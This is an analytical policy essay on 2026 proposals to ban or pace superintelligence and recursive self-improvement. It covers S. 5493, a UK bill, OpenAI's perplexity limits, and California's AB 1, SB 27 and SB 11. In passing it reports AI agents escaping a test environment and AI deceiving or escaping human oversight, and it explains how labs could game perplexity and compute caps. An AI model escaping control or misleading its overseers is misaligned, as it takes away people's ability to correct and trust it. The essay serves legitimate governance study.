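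The definition does not fit the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" well, though. It might cover a program of modest general ability that was very good at disabling police and hospital networks, but not a brilliant scientific system that always obeyed its operators, unless officials judged that it could get around them if it tried. Those results are defensible for a security law, but the definition depends on predicting how a system would fare against the state, which is as hard to test as the disempowerment clause in S. 5493.

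Sobel also supports an amendment on emergency powers to shut down AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the amendment's definition, which covers AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would need all three capabilities to qualify, so the amendment looks narrower than the bill.

Sobel's bill is unlikely to become law because it is a private member's bill, and these very rarely pass without government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government won't support it but is exploring narrower measures on national security risks. However, in an article making his case, Sobel says more than 125 parliamentarians belong to a coalition that supports binding regulation of the most powerful AI. He wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency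 to begin international talks.

### What a ban would cost

A ban on superintelligence might lead to deaths by delaying medical advances, for example if a superintelligent system could cure a common cancer ten years sooner than people could. Supporters of a ban reply that most of AI's benefits don't require superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute argues that AI tools could help solve the most pressing problems without it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications.

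Nobody knows how much narrower tools can achieve, so the case for a ban depends partly on how one compares the deaths of patients waiting for a cure with humanity's loss of control over its future, both of which are irreversible. People who think a loss of control is even moderately likely will accept a long delay, while those who think it very unlikely will see the delay as a certain harm with a speculative benefit.

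The reply about tools fits the October 2025 statement better than it fits S. 5493. Under the bill, a company that wanted to train a large general model for drug discovery would have to wait out the pause, and the precursor list might make the models that scientists use now illegal. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

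### Whether other countries would stop

President Trump raised the objection about foreign competitors in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". On that view, an American ban would let China win. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues that no state would benefit from superintelligence, because nobody can control it and it would strip every state of its sovereignty. It concludes that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global prohibition.

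The disagreement is about whether the country that builds superintelligence first could control it. If nobody can, that country loses along with everyone else, and the only serious drawback of stopping alone is that a reckless rival might go ahead anyway. If one country could control it, a rival that had stopped alone could face disaster. RUSI's commentary assumes that governments will come to believe nobody can control it. Trump plainly doesn't believe this, and a Chinese leader who expected to keep control would have the same reason to continue.

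Trump claims that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot". If the lead is a year, the United States could pause for six months to write rules and still be ahead, as long as China didn't speed up. That supports a short pause with an end date, but S. 5493 proposes neither a short pause nor an end date. Both American proposals also try to slow rivals through international agreements and export controls, which can delay rivals but don't persuade them to stop.

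An agreement would work only if each side could check on the other. Steinhauser has called for a deal between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping that is "enforceable, verifiable", and Khanna wants one on basic inspections and safety standards. Inspectors could check limits on large training runs much more easily than some other promises, because a run above 10^25 operations needs many specialized chips and a good deal of electricity. They could count chips and ask data center operators what they were running.

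Automated AI research would be far harder to inspect. From outside, a data center where AI agents are designing their successors may look just like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need records of what the agents were doing to tell the two apart, and those records are among a lab's most valuable secrets. Khanna's embedded auditors could read them in American labs, but Chinese and American labs are unlikely to let the other country's auditors read them. A treaty limiting large training runs could therefore be enforceable some years before a treaty against RSI. But limiting large runs would no longer be enough if research became efficient enough to need only small ones.

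A domestic ban could still be useful. A country can stop its own labs from endangering its people whatever its rivals do, and the labs in the July 2026 incidents were American. But supporters should acknowledge that an American ban would reduce only the risk from American labs, and would by itself do nothing about a determined government elsewhere.

### The four cases under a ban

The image-generator start-up falls outside nearly every version. Its model is far too small to trigger the S. 5493 pause, and a program that only makes pictures can't outperform people in most domains, redesign itself or threaten the British state. The only doubt is whether deepfakes would meet the precursor about deceiving humans. A court would probably conclude that the *user* does the deceiving and that the ability to make fake photographs couldn't lead to superintelligence, but the drafters could remove the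 doubt by limiting the trait to systems that mislead their own operators. The bans would apply to image generation indirectly where it is one feature of a large general model. Other laws would still have to cover the sexual fake of the classmate.

S. 5493 poses a greater legal risk to the health-app firm than any of the rules in earlier sections. The firm doesn't train a frontier model, but it does deploy one to customers, and the bill forbids deploying a system that shows a precursor. If the model it licenses can automate AI research, the firm might break the law by using it, even just to give advice on blood pressure. It might also need a charter, if selling an app built on advanced AI counts as selling advanced AI. Khanna's plan puts the licensing duty on the model, so the firm would mainly have to check that its supplier had a license, but neither proposal would improve the medical advice.

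These bills are best suited to a large lab that uses an unreleased model to do AI research. S. 5493 explicitly covers internal deployment, and the model would display the first precursor on almost any reading. The lab would have to stop, and officials would not need to wait for a release or an attack. Khanna's ban would also apply if the model's work amounted to recursive self-improvement, and auditors would already be on site to judge whether it did. These are the only proposals so far that could halt the research itself, but they could also halt automated safety research.

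S. 5493 would cover a company that pursues superintelligence even if it had no revenue, no customers or a small computing budget, because the permanent ban has no threshold for any of them. The company's investors would also be liable. A company still years from success might not yet have a banned system, but according to the September 3 summary, the penalties also apply to attempts. A public promise to build superintelligence would be strong evidence of an attempt. Khanna's agency would concentrate on four named labs and might overlook a quieter newcomer. Sobel's bill would apply only within the United Kingdom. Under all three, officials would first have to find out that the project existed, and a company that knew its work was a crime would have a strong reason to hide it.

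## September to December 2026: proposals to limit the pace of development

Between September and December 2026, national leaders, lab executives and California legislators proposed limiting how fast AI advances or how much computing power labs use to improve it. Supporters call this pacing. A ban, by contrast, has to define the point at which research must stop. Some of the pressure came from the industry. On September 23, the day Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

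### International calls for control

Five days later, a group of national leaders called for international management of AI's risks in "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute the same day in *We must pressure AI companies*, saying this was the first time heads of state had recognized that companies can't manage these risks alone. Brakel considered the leaders' proposal for an international institution an excellent first step, but wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) immediately, until research had made it safe. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already urged this.

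An institution could take years to set up. Governments can apply pressure immediately, but companies may ignore it. Brakel also asked for investment in hardware that can verify how AI chips are used. An agreement between the United States and China would need something like this, because inspectors may not be able to recognize AI research from outside a data center.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further than a joint statement on November 30. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

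None of these topics directly limits the speed of development, although independent checks would slow a lab down if it had to wait for the results. The compact is also a plan for negotiations, and Britain may not legislate in the meantime. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill.

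### OpenAI's evolving limits

Also on November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity.

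Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next (strictly, each token). For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model assigns the four words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that assigned each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. If labs had agreed not to go below a perplexity of 3 without new safeguards, the second model would cross that limit.

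This measure has advantages over a compute threshold. An efficient successor may fall below a compute threshold, but it will have the same perplexity as a larger model that predicts text equally well. Measuring perplexity also takes little compute, and a lab can usually forecast it before a large training run ends, while particular skills are harder to forecast.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but had three objections.

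Perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. A model that can plan a week of experiments, use software tools and correct its own mistakes may predict the next word of a newspaper article no better than one that can't.

Perplexity is also easy to game. In the example above, the lab with the better model could train it to give each correct word a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Its perplexity would rise from 2 to 3, which is within the limit. If the correct word still had the highest probability each time, software that always picks the most probable word would produce the same text as before.

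Kaplan's third objection is that a perplexity limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. Labs at the limit would have to stop improving a model's predictions, but could keep rewarding it for completing tasks. The model could then get better at writing code and doing research while the perplexity that regulators were monitoring stayed the same.

These objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure. It could still be one of several, for example as an early sign that a new model should be examined more closely. But perplexity doesn't measure what Altman and Brockman want to limit. A perplexity of 2 doesn't correspond to any particular level of human ability, so someone would still have to judge how far beyond people a model with that score was.

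An agreement among labs would also bind only those that joined, and a lab that fell behind would be tempted to leave. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December that governments would need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, and that industry standards "aren't enough on their own". Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a Microsoft white paper that calls for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, including recursive self-improvement.

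### AB 1: inspectors, emergency orders and a spending test

California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on December 7, the first day of their session, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Three of them, AB 1, SB 27 and SB 11, deal directly with recursive self-improvement (RSI).

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. It would provide the state with inspectors and the power to stop a dangerous project, but would not slow development directly. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, "actual enforcement", recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, and a model threshold of 10^25 operations.

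The lower threshold would cover models trained with a tenth as much compute as SB 53 requires. Many companies can afford a training run of that size, but the strongest duties would apply only to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). SB 53 instead uses revenue above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Using spending rather than revenue would bring in well-funded companies that have no customers.

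AB 1 would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The state would assign independent evaluators to work inside large labs. An evaluator the state assigns has less reason to please the lab than one the lab invited.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, were serious enough for SB 53 to require a report. AB 1 would expand the definition of a reportable incident to cover them. Developers would have to report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

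California's Office of Emergency Services, which according to AGORA already runs SB 53's reporting system, could then issue emergency orders. Newsweek reports that an order could suspend a model's training, use or release. Officials lacked this power in July 2026, when OpenAI's unreleased agents got out of their test environment. It would help only if officials heard about an escape while it was still happening, and a one-hour deadline does little when the lab itself doesn't know, as in the Hugging Face attack.

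### SB 27: limits on computing power and new models

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the bill that would limit pace. Its author, state senator Josh Becker, fears "explosive growth in capabilities" that people couldn't control, and wants the state to be able to "throttle it back". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two main limits, both due to start on April 1, 2027:

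- **A cap on research computing.** A covered lab could use no more than a certain percentage of its computing power for frontier research and development. This includes training runs, experiments and AI agents that do research.
- **A waiting period for new models.** For a certain time after a lab last changed a frontier model's weights, it could train and evaluate the model, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security. It couldn't use the model internally to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models.

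The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait, so nobody can tell how much it would slow labs down. A cap of 80 percent might change nothing, while a cap of 10 percent could force a lab to cancel most of its training.

The California bill would cover "very large frontier developers", defined as those that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research over the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay. This threshold is close to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports Becker's estimate that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which Becker did not name.

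It is less clear who would set the limits. According to Focal News, the Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter. From July 2027, it could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require labs to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options. Legislators would therefore presumably choose the starting numbers and leave later changes to officials. That makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but it would give an emergency agency considerable power over an industry, and the agency would have to hire people who understand AI training.

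Covered labs would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, risk reduction and customers. Lifland and colleagues write that the reports would include the capabilities of each lab's models and surveys of how much AI speeds up its employees. The reports would make it easier to compare labs, which currently measure research automation in different ways.

| | SB 53, as enacted | AB 1 | SB 27 |
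|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Company test for the strongest duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier research | More than $1 billion a year spent on frontier research |
| Before a lab uses a new model for its own research | The lab's published framework must cover the risks of internal use | The lab must assess the model for catastrophic risk | The lab must wait |
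| What the state could do | Fine the lab for violations | Also order it to suspend training, use or release | Limit its research computing and internal use |

### Why a share cap is not a speed limit

CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* described SB 27 in its headline as enacting "speed limits", which work differently from a cap on the share of computing power.

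If the cap were 25 percent, a lab with 1 million chips could use 250,000 of them for research. If it then grew to 2 million chips, it could use 500,000, doubling its research computing while complying with the law. A speed limit would instead restrict the growth of research computing. For example, a rule that research computing may rise by no more than 20 percent a year would allow the lab only 300,000 chips for research after the first year, however many it bought.

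The cap would still cause a delay. Suppose the lab had been using 60 percent of its 1 million chips for research, or 600,000. The cap cuts that to 250,000. If the lab's total doubles every year, it will be allowed 600,000 research chips again when it owns 2.4 million, about 15 months later. After that, its research computing continues to double every year, always 15 months behind where it would have been. In general:

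delay = doubling time × log₂(old share ÷ cap)

A lab that had been using 30 percent would lose only about three months. A share cap therefore amounts to one long pause, after which the lab continues at its old speed. Newer chips may also be faster, and better methods get more out of every chip, so research output could recover sooner than one would expect from the chip count.

Lifland and colleagues think the bill might, "quite optimistically", delay development by a year or so. That delay could be very valuable if governments used it to negotiate wider limits and researchers used it to work on safety. But regulators would have to lower the cap repeatedly to limit growth in research computing. If the lab's total number of chips doubled every year, the cap would have to fall from 25 percent to 12.5 and then to 6.25 just to hold research at 250,000 chips.

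A share cap also gives labs an incentive to serve more customers. At 25 percent, a lab may use one more chip for research for every three it adds for customers. A company with a popular chatbot could therefore expand its research by expanding its chatbot, while one with few customers would have to leave chips idle or find another use for them. The cap would favor companies with large consumer businesses, which aren't necessarily the most careful.

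Mowshowitz reads the bill as allowing the Office of Emergency Services to later limit the rate of progress, and even to set absolute limits on capability. Those limits would need a measure of progress, and the argument over perplexity shows how hard it is to find one that labs can't game.

### What counts as research

A cap on research computing works only if officials can tell research from everything else, and much of a lab's work serves several purposes.

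Suppose a lab has 1 million chips and may use no more than 25 percent of its computing power for research. It uses 600,000 chips to serve customers, 200,000 to train and test its next model, 50,000 for safety work, and 150,000 to train its current model to check its own work and admit mistakes. That last use could count as product development because customers will get fewer wrong answers, as safety work because the model will be less likely to mislead the people overseeing it, or as research because a model that catches its own mistakes is a better AI researcher. If it counts as research, the lab is using 35 percent of its computing power for research and has broken the cap. Otherwise, the lab is using 20 percent and is within the cap.

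A minimum share for safety would add to the temptation, because the lab could use the same project to meet the minimum and stay under the cap. Exempting safety work is still reasonable, because it largely avoids the harm a ban would do to safety research. But a model used for safety research may also discover better training methods. The bill would forbid using its output to "materially improve" frontier training, so officials would have to trace where an idea came from and judge how much it helped.

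Labs could also choose a counting method that understates their research share. According to Lifland and colleagues, the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second when they use less precise numbers, which are often good enough for answering customers. Suppose a lab uses 40 of every 100 chips for research and 60 for customers, and each customer chip performs twice as many operations as each research chip. The research share is then 40 out of 160, or 25 percent, so the lab would meet the cap even though 40 percent of its chips do research. A standard measure, such as the rated capacity of the chips assigned to each purpose, would make this harder.

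Independent verification of the lab's reports would not begin until October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap, and Lifland and colleagues say the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. If AB 1 also passed, its embedded evaluators might be able to help check the figures in the meantime, provided they had access to the lab's computing records.

### The waiting period and its gaps

The waiting period deals more directly with RSI. If each system could design and train its successor in two weeks, there could be about 26 generations in a year without a limit. If every new model had to wait six months before doing research, there could be no more than two. A share cap alone couldn't prevent the 26 generations if each one needed only a small fraction of the lab's chips. Lifland and colleagues like combining the cap and the waiting period for this reason. They expect the cap to slow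 research immediately and the waiting period to matter most once AI can do all of the research.

The waiting period would also change who gets new models first. Labs now have good reasons to use their best models internally before releasing them. Under SB 27, customers could use a new model while the lab's own researchers were still waiting to use it for AI research. Outsiders would have time to find faults before the lab uses the model to help build its successor, but the public would be exposed to those faults first.

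Its largest gap is an exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 operations. Suppose the best model a lab is allowed to use for research took 10^26 operations to train a year ago, and better methods can now match it with a twentieth of the compute. The lab could train a new model with 5 × 10^24 operations and immediately use it for research. Lifland and colleagues think methods are probably already improving fast enough for such small models to overtake the older, larger ones. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

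That is good advice. The exemption does nothing to protect small companies, because the $1 billion spending test already excludes them. A covered lab that uses a small model for AI research is doing what the bill is meant to slow down. Lifland and colleagues also worry that a lab could avoid the bill altogether, because only research spending on models above 10^25 operations counts toward the $1 billion.

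Labs might also outsource the research. A start-up could buy access to a lab's newest model and immediately use it for AI research, without counting toward the lab's cap. If the lab then hired the start-up's staff or bought its results, the waiting period would achieve very little. The ban on using a new model's output might cover an obvious arrangement between the two companies, but not ideas that spread normally through the industry.

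Only the attorney general could enforce the limits. The maximum fine per violation would be $1 million a day or a percentage of the lab's worldwide annual revenue, whichever was greater. The bill leaves that percentage blank too. At $1 million a day, a lab that ignored one limit for a year would owe $365 million, which a lab spending billions on research might pay to stay ahead of its rivals. The percentage will therefore matter more than the fixed sum.

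### SB 11 and what counts as self-improvement

SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. It appears to be state senator Jerry McNerney's bill, which Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes as a temporary pause on developing RSI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a package that includes such a moratorium, stronger human oversight, safety standards and plans for shutting down unsafe AI in an emergency.

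The three California bills rely on recursive self-improvement (RSI) to very different degrees. AB 1 requires labs to assess it as a risk. If the definition is too broad, labs will write some unnecessary assessments. If it covers only a loop that runs without people, a lab could let AI do 95 percent of its research before having to consider the danger. Both mistakes would matter, but neither would make a lab's ordinary work illegal.

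SB 27's two limits hardly depend on how recursive self-improvement is defined. Lifland and colleagues read the computing cap as covering *all* frontier research, whether people or AI systems do it, although news reports describe it as a limit on computing for self-improving AI. The waiting period covers using a new model to automate that research, even if people approve every step. A lab therefore couldn't escape either limit by having a manager approve the work once a month. The drawback is that SB 27 would also slow ordinary research led by people, including work that nobody would call self-improvement.

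A moratorium on recursive self-improvement (RSI) depends completely on how RSI is defined, because every activity the definition covers must stop. The proposed federal bans on RSI have the same difficulty. SB 11 will need the most precise wording of the three, and SB 27 offers a useful model for it. Legislators could pause specific activities, such as letting a new model write the training code for its successor, without using the term "self-improvement" in the prohibition.

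### Support, objections and California's reach

Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office is suing OpenAI, sponsors both AB 1 and SB 27. Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra both support new measures, according to Focal News. Mowshowitz lists people at the labs who support both bills, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes that Google will support them. These supporters do not speak for their employers.

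The main argument for pacing is that labs can't slow down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the announcement of SB 27 that companies know how dangerous their work could be, "yet they face so much pressure to stomp on the gas". White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Adler believes competition keeps companies from adopting even basic safety practices. A shared limit would address this pressure. If one lab alone gave up half its research computing, it would fall behind its rivals, but if every leading lab did, their ranking might stay roughly the same.

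Mowshowitz now supports SB 27 because he thinks RSI could be less than a year away. A year earlier, he would not have endorsed a bill like it, because he would have been too worried that officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively. Lifland and colleagues worry that the bill would do too little, too late. Their median forecasts for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers range from May 2027 to later that year, so a cap that began on April 1 might be in force for only weeks before AI reached that level. They have also advised one of the bill's sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so their long list of the bill's weaknesses is more persuasive than their enthusiasm for it.

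Even the April date is ambitious. California legislators begin their regular work on January 4, and an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. For the law to take effect sooner, two-thirds of both houses would have to pass it as an urgency measure. If the fastest forecasts are right, there would be almost no time for a normal legislative process, let alone for a new team at the Office of Emergency Services to learn its job.

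Some people who want more regulation dislike the share cap. The pseudonymous commentator Roon thinks AB 1 seems good and supports other parts of SB 27, but worries about a cap based on a fraction of computing power. The common objection that frontier rules protect big labs from competition is weaker here, because the limits would apply only to the largest developers and would leave smaller rivals free to catch up.

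A rival spending just under $1 billion on research, or a Chinese lab outside California's jurisdiction, could continue at full speed, which is also a problem for safety. If the leading labs' advantage shrank, they might feel more pressure to take less care over safety in whatever work the law still allowed. How much this matters depends on the size of their lead and the length of the delay.

California has more influence than most states because so many of the leading labs are there, and they can't easily move thousands of researchers to avoid a law. Irene Liu, who directs Stanford Law School's AI Initiative, told Focal News that the state feels a need to regulate companies based there, especially while the federal government isn't acting.

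But much of a lab's computing happens in other states. If a San Francisco lab runs its experiments in Texas, California would be limiting what happens in a Texas data center. The lab might argue that only Congress can regulate commerce between states to that extent. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on how pigs must be housed if their pork is sold in California, even if the pigs are raised in other states. That ruling helps Becker, although the pork law depended on a sale in California, and SB 27 would restrict research that may never lead to one. AB 1 is easier to defend on this point, because an evaluator in a San Francisco office is clearly inside the state.

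### A federal law could override the state bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Newsweek, it would create a federal framework for AI and, for three years after becoming law, override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced the bill by early December 2026, and the new Congress begins on January 3.

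The word "development" determines which laws states would keep. According to Newsweek's description, they could still enforce laws on how people *use* AI, such as those against sexual deepfakes. General laws that don't mention AI should also remain enforceable, including the public nuisance law that part of Bonta's lawsuit relies on.

The draft would put the rules for frontier labs at risk. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to manage the risks of their models before release, and AB 1 would place evaluators where labs build those models. SB 27 and SB 11 are intended to regulate development. A court might let some provisions stand, such as whistleblower protections, but the draft would remove most of what states have done about unreleased models and leave most of their work on consumer tools in place.

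There are good reasons to want a single national rule. If California capped research at 25 percent of computing power and New York at 40 percent, a lab would have to follow the stricter rule or argue about which state's rule covered which chips. Only the federal government can negotiate with China, and its intelligence agencies can look for secret projects elsewhere. Weak, inconsistent state limits could also mislead people into thinking that development was under control.

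Those reasons support a federal law that covers the same dangers, but not removing state rules before deciding what should replace them. Research automation at Anthropic grew greatly within six months of 2026, so three years is a long time to go without rules on development if the federal framework is weak. Congress could preempt a state duty only where a federal duty addresses the same risk. For example, a federal program that put inspectors inside labs could replace AB 1's evaluators, but a federal duty to publish safety plans would not replace SB 27's waiting period.

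### The four cases under pacing rules

These proposals would have little effect on the image-generator start-up. Its model is far below 10^25 operations and its budget is far below $100 million, so AB 1's strongest duties and SB 27's limits wouldn't apply, and a moratorium on RSI shouldn't affect an image generator. The federal draft could affect the start-up slightly. Under the draft, a state could still punish the user who made the sexual fake, but a state law that banned making the software, as Minnesota's does, might count as regulating development.

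The health-app firm also falls outside the California bills because it uses a model that someone else trained. SB 27 would let the lab sell it access to a new model immediately. The bill might also make access cheaper, since a lab could expand its research only by devoting more computing power to customers or safety. The main risk is an emergency order under AB 1. A careful firm would keep a second supplier, because if the state suspended the model, the app would immediately stop working, as apps built on Anthropic's models did in June 2026.

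Pacing rules most affect a large lab that uses an unreleased model for its own AI research. AB 1 would require the lab to assess the model before putting it to work, with a state-assigned evaluator on site. SB 27 would bar the model from automated AI research until the waiting period ended, though it could work on safety in the meantime. After that, its computing would count toward the cap. If the model took more than 10^25 operations to train, these rules would slow the research without stopping it. SB 27's exemption would let a model below that threshold start work at once.

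A company that aims at superintelligence and sells nothing would be a large developer under AB 1 once it had trained a model using more than 10^25 operations and was spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Its lack of revenue would no longer keep it out of that category. SB 27 would apply only once its research spending passed $1 billion, and until then the company could use all its chips to build superintelligence. Above that threshold, the bill would affect it more than any other lab. Under a 25 percent cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 25,000 for research and, with no customers to serve, would have to use the rest for safety work, rent them out or switch them off.
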